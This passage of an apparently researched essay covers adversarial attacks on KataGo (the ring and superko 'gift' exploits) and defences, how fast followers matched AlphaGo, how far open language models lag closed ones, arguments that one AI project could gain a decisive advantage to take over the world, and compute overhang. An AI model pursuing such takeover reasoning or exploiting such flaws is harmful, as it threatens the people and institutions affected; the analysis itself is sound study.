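In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. He had used the same approach for the problem from the *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Over time he added positions that players found online, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, this training had enabled KataGo to win all 50 test games against the original adversary using only 32 playouts a move.

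The researchers then resumed training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 playouts, using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment against later networks and two more defences.

| Defence | Network attacked | New attack | KataGo's playouts | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
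| Starting positions | December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Starting positions | May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | Final network | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | Final network | Long ring with many loose stones | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional layers | 16-layer network | Ring with crowded surroundings | 65,536 | 78% |

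The gift attack is unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the game so that the rule blocks the recapture. A group that had looked dead then survives. KataGo's network had the information it needed to foresee this, because one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Training the attack took 6 percent as much compute as training the network it beat, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

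For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 playouts, and it kept beating the earlier ones. It still lost to new variations on the ring that people find no harder to handle than the old ones.

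The defence did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 playouts won 4 percent at 4,096, and more training did not help it. The bottleneck for the defenders was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think the weakness might eventually be removed by a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or by training against a population of different opponents instead of having a single program play itself.

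The transformer was a test of Wu's idea that convolutional layers caused the weakness because they view the board locally. It had the same weakness, and it even lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. Convolutions are therefore unlikely to be the cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The result also gives little reason to expect that KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 solved the problem on its own. But those networks are different, and their run includes games that start from ring positions, so it would take a new attack to find out whether they still have the weakness.

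### What remains of "superhuman"

This research does not change the match records behind the claims of superhuman strength, including Master's 60 wins and the prototype's 20–0. The programs still beat people who play normally.

But those records come from games against opponents who didn't know about the ring attack. Pelrine is not a professional, and his results suggest that any strong player who learned the pattern could regularly beat the versions without defences. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still fail in a way that no competent human would. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, that a program should not make game-losing mistakes a person would avoid. None of the programs they tested met it.

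The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the programs. Few human players have faced an opponent that trained on a million games against a frozen copy of them, and human players can change their play after one loss, while a fixed network makes the same mistake in the next game. The ability to adjust is part of playing strength, however, and the programs lack it.

The adversary also shows that wins against other programs can be misleading evidence of strength. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to beginners. A win over a superhuman program is good evidence of strength only if the winner also plays well against other opponents. KataGo's June 2019 network meets that condition, because it did well in tens of thousands of games against many different Leela Zero and ELF networks. Jang's 77 percent is weaker evidence because it came against a single KataGo network,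 although there is no sign that his program wins by a trick.

Each of these groups wrote or adapted its own software, trained its own network and got a very strong player, so they independently confirmed that DeepMind's recipe works. But because the programs share a weakness, for judging how reliable such a player is they are closer to one experiment repeated several times. SAI grew out of Leela Zero's code, and Leela Zero trained on ELF's games, so a flaw could in principle have passed from one to another.

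The transformer shows that this isn't necessary. It uses a different type of network, and Tseng and colleagues trained it only on its own games, but it still misjudged rings. Self-play is the most likely common cause. A program that plays only itself rarely faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose, and if both sides misjudge a position in the same way, neither punishes the mistake. Nobody has yet shown this directly, and the fault could lie in how neural networks learn in general. A program trained against varied opponents would be a more independent test than another one trained with AlphaZero's method.

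## What the followers' speed says about how long a lead lasts

Less than four years after AlphaGo first beat a professional, at least four other groups had programs that could beat the best players in normal games. Writers on AI have used Go as evidence in debates about whether one developer could pull far ahead of the rest. What Go shows about this depends on how one measures a lead and whether the conditions that helped the followers exist elsewhere.

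### Lags from different starting dates

A follower's lag is the time another group takes to match a capability, counted from either its first demonstration or its publication. In Go, those two dates are far apart. The last column of this table counts from the 2016 *Nature* paper for Fine Art and from the October 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper for the other programs. All lags are in months.

| Follower's result | Date | Since Fan Hui's defeat (October 2015) | Since Master's 60 wins (New Year 2017) | Since the paper the group followed |
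|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art first beats a professional | August 2016 | 10 | Came before them | 7 |
| Fine Art first beats a world champion | November 2016 | 13 | Came before them | 9 |
| Fine Art wins about 90% of games against champions | February 2017 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| ELF prototype wins its first 14 games against top Korean professionals | May 2018 | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Leela Zero probably superhuman | Middle to end of 2018 | 33 to 39 | 18 to 24 | 9 to 14 |
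| KataGo beats ELF's final network | June 2019 | 44 | 29 | 20 |

Facebook's lag is 31, 16 or 6 months, depending on the starting point. The 31 months include about two years before Facebook started work on ELF OpenGo, so they are a poor measure of how hard the job was. The 6 months are a better measure, but they begin only when DeepMind published its method. DeepMind's time alone at the top is best measured from its demonstration to the success of the quickest follower. The quickest was Fine Art, which took 13 months to beat a world champion once and about 16 to beat champions regularly.

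The length of the lead also depends on which milestones are compared. The 13-month figure starts with AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, a second-dan professional, and ends with a harder feat. Fine Art first beat a professional 10 months after AlphaGo did, and first beat a world champion 8 months after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol. But Fine Art's wins were single games on Tencent's server, while AlphaGo's came in formal matches.

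DeepMind also chose when to publish, which set the date from which its lead is counted. It kept the match against Fan Hui private for more than three months and announced the result together with the paper. It waited longer after Master's wins. In May 2017 the American Go Association reported that DeepMind would soon publish a paper on Master's design, but the paper that came out in October was about AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program. Counting from October therefore leaves out nine months when DeepMind had a program as strong as Master and other groups had only the method published in 2016.

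Groups that tried and gave up are missing from the table because they have no date to enter. Leaving them out doesn't affect the lag of the quickest follower, but it makes the typical lag look shorter than it was.

### From Go to AI in general

The argument from Go to short leads in AI has four steps:

1. Several groups matched DeepMind quickly.
2. They did it with small teams and modest resources.
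3. The reasons they could do this apply to AI in general.
4. So whoever makes a breakthrough in AI will not stay ahead for long.

The groups certainly became strong enough to beat people, but it is less clear that they matched DeepMind. When Fine Art began to beat champions regularly, it was probably weaker than Master. When Facebook's prototype beat the Korean professionals, DeepMind had already trained the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which it rated about 880 points above the three-day version. KataGo's later networks may well have caught up with DeepMind, but no one knows when.

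DeepMind had also stopped competing. The American Go Association reported that at the end of the Wuzhen summit in May 2017, Hassabis and David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, announced that the match against Ke Jie had been the program's last. Their team would move on to general methods that might help with diseases, energy use or new materials. DeepMind kept publishing papers on programs that played Go, but its main aim was no longer to make them stronger at the game, so the strength that followers had to match rose little after AlphaGo Zero.

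Suppose a follower always needs 12 months to reach the leader's present position. The follower draws level after a year if the leader stops, but stays a year behind for as long as the leader keeps improving. In both cases, the dates when each first beat professionals are 12 months apart. The table of Go lags uses dates of this kind, so it can't be used to distinguish a lead that ended from one that would have lasted if DeepMind had carried on.

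The claim about small teams and modest resources holds better for team size than for computing power. Tencent's team had 13 people, and Pascutto and Wu each started alone. But the fastest reproduction of AlphaGo Zero used the most hardware. Facebook took 6 months with 2,000 GPUs, Leela Zero took 9 to 14 months with several hundred volunteers, and Wu took 20 months with 28 GPUs. Wu's delay came mostly from research, since his final run lasted only 19 days, and much of that research built on earlier programs. No follower matched both Facebook's speed and Wu's low hardware use. Leela Zero came closest, with help from Facebook's games after May 2018.

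### Why following was easy

DeepMind made it easier for other groups to follow by explaining what it had done. Hassabis told reporters in Wuzhen that he was happy for others to use the research, and estimated that Fine Art and DeepZenGo were at around 9-dan level, the top professional rank.

Fine Art was regularly beating champions by February 2017, when its team had only the 2016 paper to go on. This suggests that a follower didn't need the AlphaGo Zero paper to catch up with the best humans. Fine Art's two-stone games of 2018 aren't evidence of this, because Tencent may have adopted the newer method by then. The AlphaGo Zero paper mattered more to groups with fewer advantages. Tencent had a cloud-computing business and a server where many professionals played, while Pascutto, using the newer method, needed only the rules of Go and other people's graphics cards.

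Fine Art is only a partial check because its developers still had DeepMind's detailed first paper. No group built a superhuman Go program without any of DeepMind's papers. The closest case is DarkForest, Facebook's earlier program. Its developers had combined a network trained on human games with tree search by the end of 2015, before DeepMind published anything on AlphaGo. In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, DarkForest lost to Kobayashi Koichi despite a three-stone handicap in its favor. Facebook had found part of the method independently but was still far behind, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to find the rest.

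Even if DeepMind had kept its methods secret, anyone could see after the match in Seoul that a strong Go program was possible, and the public knew that DeepMind worked on neural networks. Other companies would have known from that alone that the problem was worth the money.

A second condition was that AlphaGo itself didn't help DeepMind's researchers build their next program faster. DeepMind gained prestige and a method it could use elsewhere, but AlphaGo could not write code, design experiments or improve chips.

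A lead can grow if the leader's system speeds up the leader's research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its system makes its research 20 percent faster than the follower's. In the next year the leader does work that would take the follower 14.4 months, so the lead grows to 8.4 months. If the leader publishes half of what it learns, or sells the tool to its rival, the gap may shrink instead. Go offers no evidence on how these effects balance, because results were shared but the systems did not speed up research.

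Superhuman Go was also unusually easy to reproduce for reasons unrelated to DeepMind's choices. The rules are exact and public, so every group could generate unlimited training data, and a match between two programs quickly shows whether a change has helped. Most problems outside games lack one or both of these advantages.

### The debate about leads

On 21 October 2017, four days before Pascutto released the first version of Leela Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, revisited an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson in light of AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought that "foom", a very rapid rise in an AI system's abilities, was plausible. By his account, Hanson expected AI to progress through accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components that many companies would develop and trade, so no single laboratory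 should get far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, with a simpler design than its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than professionals, without any AI system improving itself. If nobody else could build an AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, the reason must be Google's TPUs, DeepMind's private expertise in using known ideas, or both.

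Neither hardware nor expertise turned out to be much of a barrier. Facebook caught up with the professionals in six months using ordinary graphics processors, and Leela Zero's volunteers used home computers. DeepMind's expertise did matter in the details, as MiniGo's trouble with the starting value of untried moves shows, but outsiders could work out most of them or learn them from one another.

The simplicity that impressed Yudkowsky also explains why others followed so fast, since a method with no handwritten features and no human games has few parts to copy. A simple breakthrough can put one group suddenly ahead and still be easy to reproduce, so the followers' speed does not settle the dispute in Hanson's favor. KataGo, which combined ideas from several earlier projects, looks more like the world that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. But Wu combined them after the breakthrough, and doing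 so reduced the computation needed for superhuman play but was not necessary to achieve it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the same system would master chess. Another doubted it, because chess rewards fast, exact calculation and its small board suits this kind of network less well. DeepMind's AlphaZero paper appeared in December, and about 14 months later the volunteers' Leela Chess Zero was among the strongest chess programs. So others followed quickly in at least one other game. This gives some support to the claim that the causes were general, though chess, like Go, has exact rules and free training data.

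Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, gave a contrary example in a comment he added years later. He judged that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, unless unpublished systems had passed it earlier. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper too, so publishing a method does not guarantee a follower within months. GPT-3 was expensive to train, and for some time few other companies thought it was worth the money.

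A more basic objection to the argument from Go is that a short lead may still be enough to matter. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made this case against people who expected gradual progress spread over many competing projects. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. His reasoning went as follows:

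1. Several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.
2. The researcher Paul Christiano expected the transition to advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.
3. Thirty years of the Industrial Revolution would then correspond to between 3 years and about 4 months.
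4. Leads of that size are normal in technology, so one project could get far enough ahead.

Kokotajlo answered the usual objection, that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, with a simple model in which each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose nine projects each produce 10 innovations a year, a tenth produces 12, and all of them publish half. After a year, the leader can use the 51 public innovations and its own 6 secret ones, or 57 in all, while each of the others can use 56. The leader's advantage grows by one every year, even though the other nine together produce 90 innovations a year.

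In this model, a lead consists of what a project keeps secret. DeepMind published its method and withheld mainly its code and trained networks, so the model predicts a short lead in Go too. The followers' speed therefore can't count against Kokotajlo's argument, which concerns leaders who stop publishing. His example of secrecy is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union needed four more years to make despite having spies in the Manhattan Project.

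Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would reach such an advantage at 30 percent or more. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed. The conversion between eras is an obvious weak point. If a leader is a year ahead when everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, its followers can cover that year's work in about five weeks. Each week of lead then covers ten times as much research, but the leader has only a tenth as many weeks, so the lead grows only if something keeps the followers slower. Kokotajlo had argued that leaks and spying would not speed up with research, but this would protect a leader only from rivals who can't make the same discoveries themselves.

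*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more groups can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each group can reach a higher level on its existing budget. The groups with the most compute can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even while old ones spread.

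KataGo's history fits both. Its 2020 run passed the June 2019 network after about 1 GPU-year, and 18 GPU-years took it about 1,000 rating points further. A company with Facebook's hardware and Wu's techniques could presumably have built a much stronger program in 2019 than either of them did. None did, because there is little use for a stronger program when existing ones already beat every professional. So in Go the access effect was the one people noticed.

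### How far behind open language models are

Language models are now the main place to look for follower lags. The most thoroughly measured lag is between closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, and open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its list *Open-weight models* collects further comparisons, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

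| What was compared | When | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2023 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
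| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo, the best US open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | About 6 months |

As in Go, the measured lag depends on how it is defined. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model can count as level even if its estimated score is lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

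Raschka counts the days back from an open model's release to the first closed model with the same score. The lag he reports then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 even though its score hadn't changed. The Go table records each program when it caught up, so its lags are comparable to the 64-day figure.

Different tests can give different lags for the same model. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the model had only then caught up with GPT-4, which was more than a year old.

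The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. AISI, however, thinks its tests slightly underrate open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. As a partial check, CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Those lags are six and four months, and the second matches the lag on AISI's short tasks.

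It is uncertain whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for most of 2025, so its figures of 4 to 7 months suggest that the gap narrowed. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months came three months later but from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, could fall nine months behind. It attributes this to tighter US controls on chips and rented computing, but gives no source for the estimate.

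Companies with closed models follow one another even more closely. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.9 and 155.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later. Each score is uncertain by several points, so by this measure none of the three had a detectable lead.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

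The lags for language models are about as long as the lag between the AlphaGo Zero paper and Facebook's prototype. In both fields, well-funded companies reached a known capability within months, and smaller groups then built on what those companies released. But while the best closed language models improved greatly, the open models' average lag on Epoch AI's index grew only from three months to four. This is stronger evidence for short leads than anything in Go, where the level to match barely rose after 2017.

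Leading companies also publish much less about how they train their models than DeepMind did about AlphaGo. If followers needed a paper as detailed as DeepMind's 2016 paper, open models should be much further behind than they are. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be one reason they aren't. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, although several of the laboratories deny it. Something similar happened in Go when Leela Zero trained on games played by Facebook's networks. But Facebook gave its program away, while a company that sells access to a language model can try to detect distillation and hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. How long a lead lasts may therefore depend partly on how well such defences work, and the history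 of Go provides no evidence about that.

Go and language models differ even more in the resources a follower needs. KataGo's June 2019 run took about 10^21 operations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, which is several thousand times as many. The two counts cover different kinds of arithmetic, but correcting for that would not bring a model like Kimi within reach of one researcher with 28 graphics processors. The followers in language models are companies with large budgets. Cheaper access comes later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

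Language models can help with the research that improves them, which Go programs could not do. They write code and run experiments, as Claude did in Jang's Go project. A company that keeps its best model to itself could use it to work faster than its rivals. The measured lags start from public release, so they would not show such a lead at first. Raschka likewise notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his figures earlier with private models. The equivalent in Go is the period between Fan Hui's defeat and its announcement.

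Finally, an open AI model that is six months behind can still do serious harm, while a Go program that far behind is only slightly weaker. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the hacking abilities of today's closed models. Developers can't withdraw an open model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

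## What KataGo's savings say about the compute a breakthrough needs

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games. Eighteen months later, Wu trained a program that was probably about as strong on at most 28 GPUs. If his more efficient methods were already within reach in 2017, DeepMind could have made its breakthrough with much less compute, and a rival with modest hardware could have made it too. Forecasters call gaps like this "overhang", a term they use for several different things.

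### Hardware overhang, algorithmic overhang and catch-up progress

A hardware overhang exists when the available hardware exceeds what a new algorithm needs, so that performance can jump when the algorithm arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up the prediction that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010) summarised their talk in *Why early singularities are softer*, which contrasts two cases:

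- **Hardware is the bottleneck.** Researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine for it. They have little computing power left for more copies, so its effects grow only as fast as hardware does.
- **Software is the bottleneck.** Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can run many copies, or much faster ones, right away.

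The surplus in the software case is the hardware overhang, which is spare compute for running a finished program, not for training one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term the same way. Go had a large overhang. Facebook's prototype beat the Korean professionals on a single V100, so the 2,000 V100s that later trained the final network could have played 2,000 such games at once. A commenter on a forum post about chess programs noted that KataGo reaches a 5-dan amateur rank on one processor core with a single playout a move, roughly the level of the best programs before AlphaGo. An ordinary computer of that time could presumably have run the network if anyone had known how to train it.

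An algorithmic overhang exists if, when someone first achieves a capability, training methods that need much less compute are within reach but nobody has found or applied them yet. Whether KataGo's savings over AlphaGo Zero show such an overhang depends on which methods were within reach in October 2017.

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a level someone has already reached. KataGo's 2020 run is a clean example because it passed the June 2019 network after about 1 GPU-year instead of 1.4, on the same type of processor. Large savings after a breakthrough don't by themselves show an algorithmic overhang, because the better methods may depend on ideas that nobody could have had before seeing the first program work.

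Other writers use these terms differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. It suggests avoiding "compute overhang" or defining it at every use, but names the ability to scale up the largest training runs quickly as the best candidate for a fixed meaning. A commenter on that post preferred to ask whether one or a few easy insights would let developers build general AI with far less compute than today's largest runs. That question is close to the algorithmic overhang described here, though the commenter conceded that it is fuzzy because nobody can say in advance which insights are easy. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* uses "algorithmic overhang" for the claim that the brain has a far better learning algorithm than today's neural networks. A commenter there thought others would call this a hardware overhang.

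### The argument from KataGo

The case for an algorithmic overhang in Go has four steps:

1. KataGo matched a top result with about a fiftieth of the compute, less than two years after the AlphaGo Zero paper.
2. Several of its ideas are older than that paper.
3. So much cheaper methods were within reach when the breakthrough came.
4. A well-resourced group could have used them at once, either to get the same program cheaply or to get a much stronger one for the same money.

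With Wu's code and a hundred gaming cards, a small company could have trained a superhuman program within a month of DeepMind's announcement. KataGo's self-play took the equivalent of about 60 billion evaluations of a 20x256 network, and Pascutto's GTX 1080 Ti could do roughly 340 a second in October 2017. One such card would have needed 5.6 years, so a hundred would have needed about three weeks.

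The methods are harder to date. Facebook's DarkForest predicted the opponent's reply and the final territory in 2015, and CGI's developers described their value network with 41 outputs in 2017, before the AlphaGo Zero paper. Handmade inputs such as liberties and ladders were common in Go programs by then. In Wu's ablation runs, removing these three groups of ideas slowed training by factors of 1.30, 1.65 and 1.55, which multiply to about 3.3. But his work on global pooling began in December 2017, and he devised playout cap randomization and forced playouts himself. Ideas already in print therefore explain a factor of about 3.3 in the 50-fold saving, or a little under a third on a logarithmic scale.

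Some of the remaining savings came from ideas that were probably not very hard to find, since several people came upon each of them within two years. Pascutto and the other members of his mailing list thought of starting with a small network and using fewer playouts within days of the paper's publication. Growing the network saved KataGo a factor of about 1.7, which brings the total to 5.7. Wu noted that the developers of other AlphaZero-like projects, including Leela Chess Zero and MiniGo, were using layers similar to global pooling without having formally published them.

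Step 4 is the weakest, because two well-resourced groups knew some of these ideas and left them out on purpose. When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, it removed almost all of AlphaGo's handmade inputs to show that the program could learn without human knowledge. Facebook's team left out the prediction of the opponent's reply to stay faithful to AlphaZero.

### What a first success costs and what it gives away

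Wu started with knowledge that DeepMind did not have. He knew that self-play from random weights leads to superhuman Go, how large a network was enough, and roughly how strong it should become. He could also rate his networks against dozens of Leela Zero versions of known strength. Without these reference points, a group has trouble telling a method that learns slowly from one that will never work, or a plateau from a bug. Sandberg argued in 2010 that adding people can't speed up some steps in research, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its results. He guessed that 10,000 researchers working for a year could not beat 1,000 working for ten years. KataGo built on a sequence of such experiments, including the Leela Zero contributor's work on playout numbers. A well-funded group in 2017 could not simply have bought those results.

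The first group to reach a result also uses extra compute to get there sooner. AlphaGo Zero's short run took three days, while KataGo's took 19, and a faster run takes more computation in total. One outside estimate puts the cost of the three-day run at about 3 million dollars. Cutting that by a factor of 50 would have saved DeepMind slightly less than 3 million dollars, which is little to a company like Google if finding the savings delays the result by even a few months. DeepMind therefore had no strong reason to look for them, which weakens the claim that its compute was necessary. It also means we can infer little about the cheapest possible method from what DeepMind spent.

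DeepMind wanted generality too. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi with nearly the same algorithm, and neither game has territory whose owner a network could predict. Techniques that apply only to Go account for a factor of about 2.6 of the savings in Wu's ablation runs. His wider principle, that a network learns faster if it also predicts the parts of an outcome, might apply to other problems. He suggested that a program acting alone could predict its own future actions or what its environment will do next. But someone has to work out which parts to predict for each new problem.

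The size of the overhang also depends on the baseline. Part of the factor of 50 probably reflects Facebook's own choices, and the estimated saving compared with DeepMind's three-day run is only about a factor of 15.

The overhang in Go was roughly a factor of at least 3, based on ideas in print by October 2017, and at most about 15, based on the comparison with DeepMind's short run. For a method that also has to work in other games, the range is about 2 to 6. The lower figure counts only the savings from predicting the opponent's reply and growing the network, and the upper one is the 15 with the Go-specific factor removed. The overhang was therefore real, but much smaller than a factor of 50.

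The larger saving may have come before the breakthrough. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play video games, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match it at Go. If so, AlphaGo's new design reduced the compute needed for superhuman Go by more than all of Wu's later improvements did. A capability tends to appear when better methods bring its cost down to what the richest interested group will pay, and there is no reason to expect the first successful method to be close to the cheapest possible.

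### One gain read in two ways

The benefit of global pooling can be measured as greater strength or as less compute. In Wu's ablation runs, it added 176 Elo points at equal compute, enough to win about 73 percent of games, or reduced the compute needed for equal strength by a factor of 1.6. Both numbers come from the same two learning curves. The factor of 1.6 is an example of the access effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, and the 176 points are an example of their performance effect.

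To estimate what a factor of 50 would buy at the top, we need to know how many points each doubling of compute adds. Four comparisons from DeepMind's and KataGo's runs give similar answers:

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pooling, two-day runs | 1.6 times | 176 | 260 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run to 40-day run | About 12 times (est.) | 880 | 250 |
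| KataGo's 2020 run, day 15 to day 157 | 15 times | 960 | 240 |
| KataGo's 2020 run, day 64 to day 117 | 2 times | 163 | 170 |

A factor of 50 in compute is 5.6 doublings, which would add between 900 and 1,500 Elo points. A program that leads by 900 points wins more than 99 percent of its games. If DeepMind had used Wu's methods with the compute from its 40-day run, it might have built a program that beat AlphaGo Zero about as easily as AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessors.

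The estimate is probably too high. The ratings come from games among related networks, which exaggerate progress, and they don't account for the extra time that larger networks take per playout. Gains must also shrink as play approaches perfection, though nobody knows how far away that is. A higher rating would not have removed every weakness either, since the 2022 KataGo network took about 30 times as much compute as the June 2019 network and still lost to the ring attack.

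Hardly anyone wanted those extra points in Go, but customers pay for better language models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies put all their gains in cost efficiency into training smarter models. An algorithmic overhang at such a company would show up as an unexpectedly strong model, and the training bill might not fall.

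### Old and new chess programs

We can study progress over a longer period in chess, because people have written strong chess programs for decades and many of the old ones still run. Hippke measured how much of the progress came from better programs and how much from faster computers.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Garry Kasparov's level with a modern program, Stockfish 8. He started from the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat Kasparov, then the world champion. He limited the number of positions Stockfish could search and had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He then used published speed tests to work out which year's computers could search enough positions to match Kasparov.

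Stockfish 8's rating dropped to about 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 at 100 MHz, a desktop chip that went on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million. A desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did, had Stockfish 8 existed. Hippke put the largest gap at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap shrinks on older machines, which are too slow to do much with any algorithm.

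He warned that he had given Stockfish the same amount of memory throughout, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. Slow hardware also hurt neural networks more. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish to reach the same level, and some old computers could not run a large network at all. An overhang may therefore be smaller for methods that depend on newer kinds of chips.

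In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano asked for the reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware. He wanted to separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. Programmers tune modern programs for modern machines, so comparing programs at a modern level of play includes the effect of that tuning and makes software progress look larger than it would at an older level.

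Hippke ran two such tests in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. The 2021 version played about as well as the 2013 version when he cut its search to about a thirtieth, although he based this on only ten games. The two ratios are nearly the same, so adaptation to bigger computers seems to have mattered little over those eight years.

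The other test covered about 25 years, starting with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. On modern hardware, it drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest. Hippke estimated from that result that about 200 times more compute had added 274 points to Rebel's rating, out of a total gap of 1,215. By that estimate, hardware accounted for 23 percent of the progress and software for 77 percent. Over the eight years between the two Stockfish versions, hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent, depending on which ratings he used.

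The split between hardware and software changes with the time span because each doubling of compute adds less strength than the one before. A very slow program gains about 300 points from a doubling, and a fast one perhaps 30. Over a long period, an old program uses up the large early gains from faster hardware, so the rest of its deficit counts as software. No single percentage therefore describes progress in chess, and the factor of 50 in Go likewise holds only at the strength where Wu measured it. An older survey by Grace, cited in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware in several fields, which is near Hippke's result for the shorter period.

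The chess results are good evidence of a hardware overhang but poor evidence of an algorithmic one. Desktop computers were fast enough in 1994, but Stockfish 8 came out in 2016 after two more decades of work by many programmers, so nobody in 1997 was a few easy ideas away from it. Some of its knowledge may also come from huge numbers of games played on computers that did not exist in 1994, which is why Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge or at least measure it. KataGo's methods are stronger evidence of an algorithmic overhang, because one researcher found or combined them within 20 months of the paper.

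### Estimates for language models

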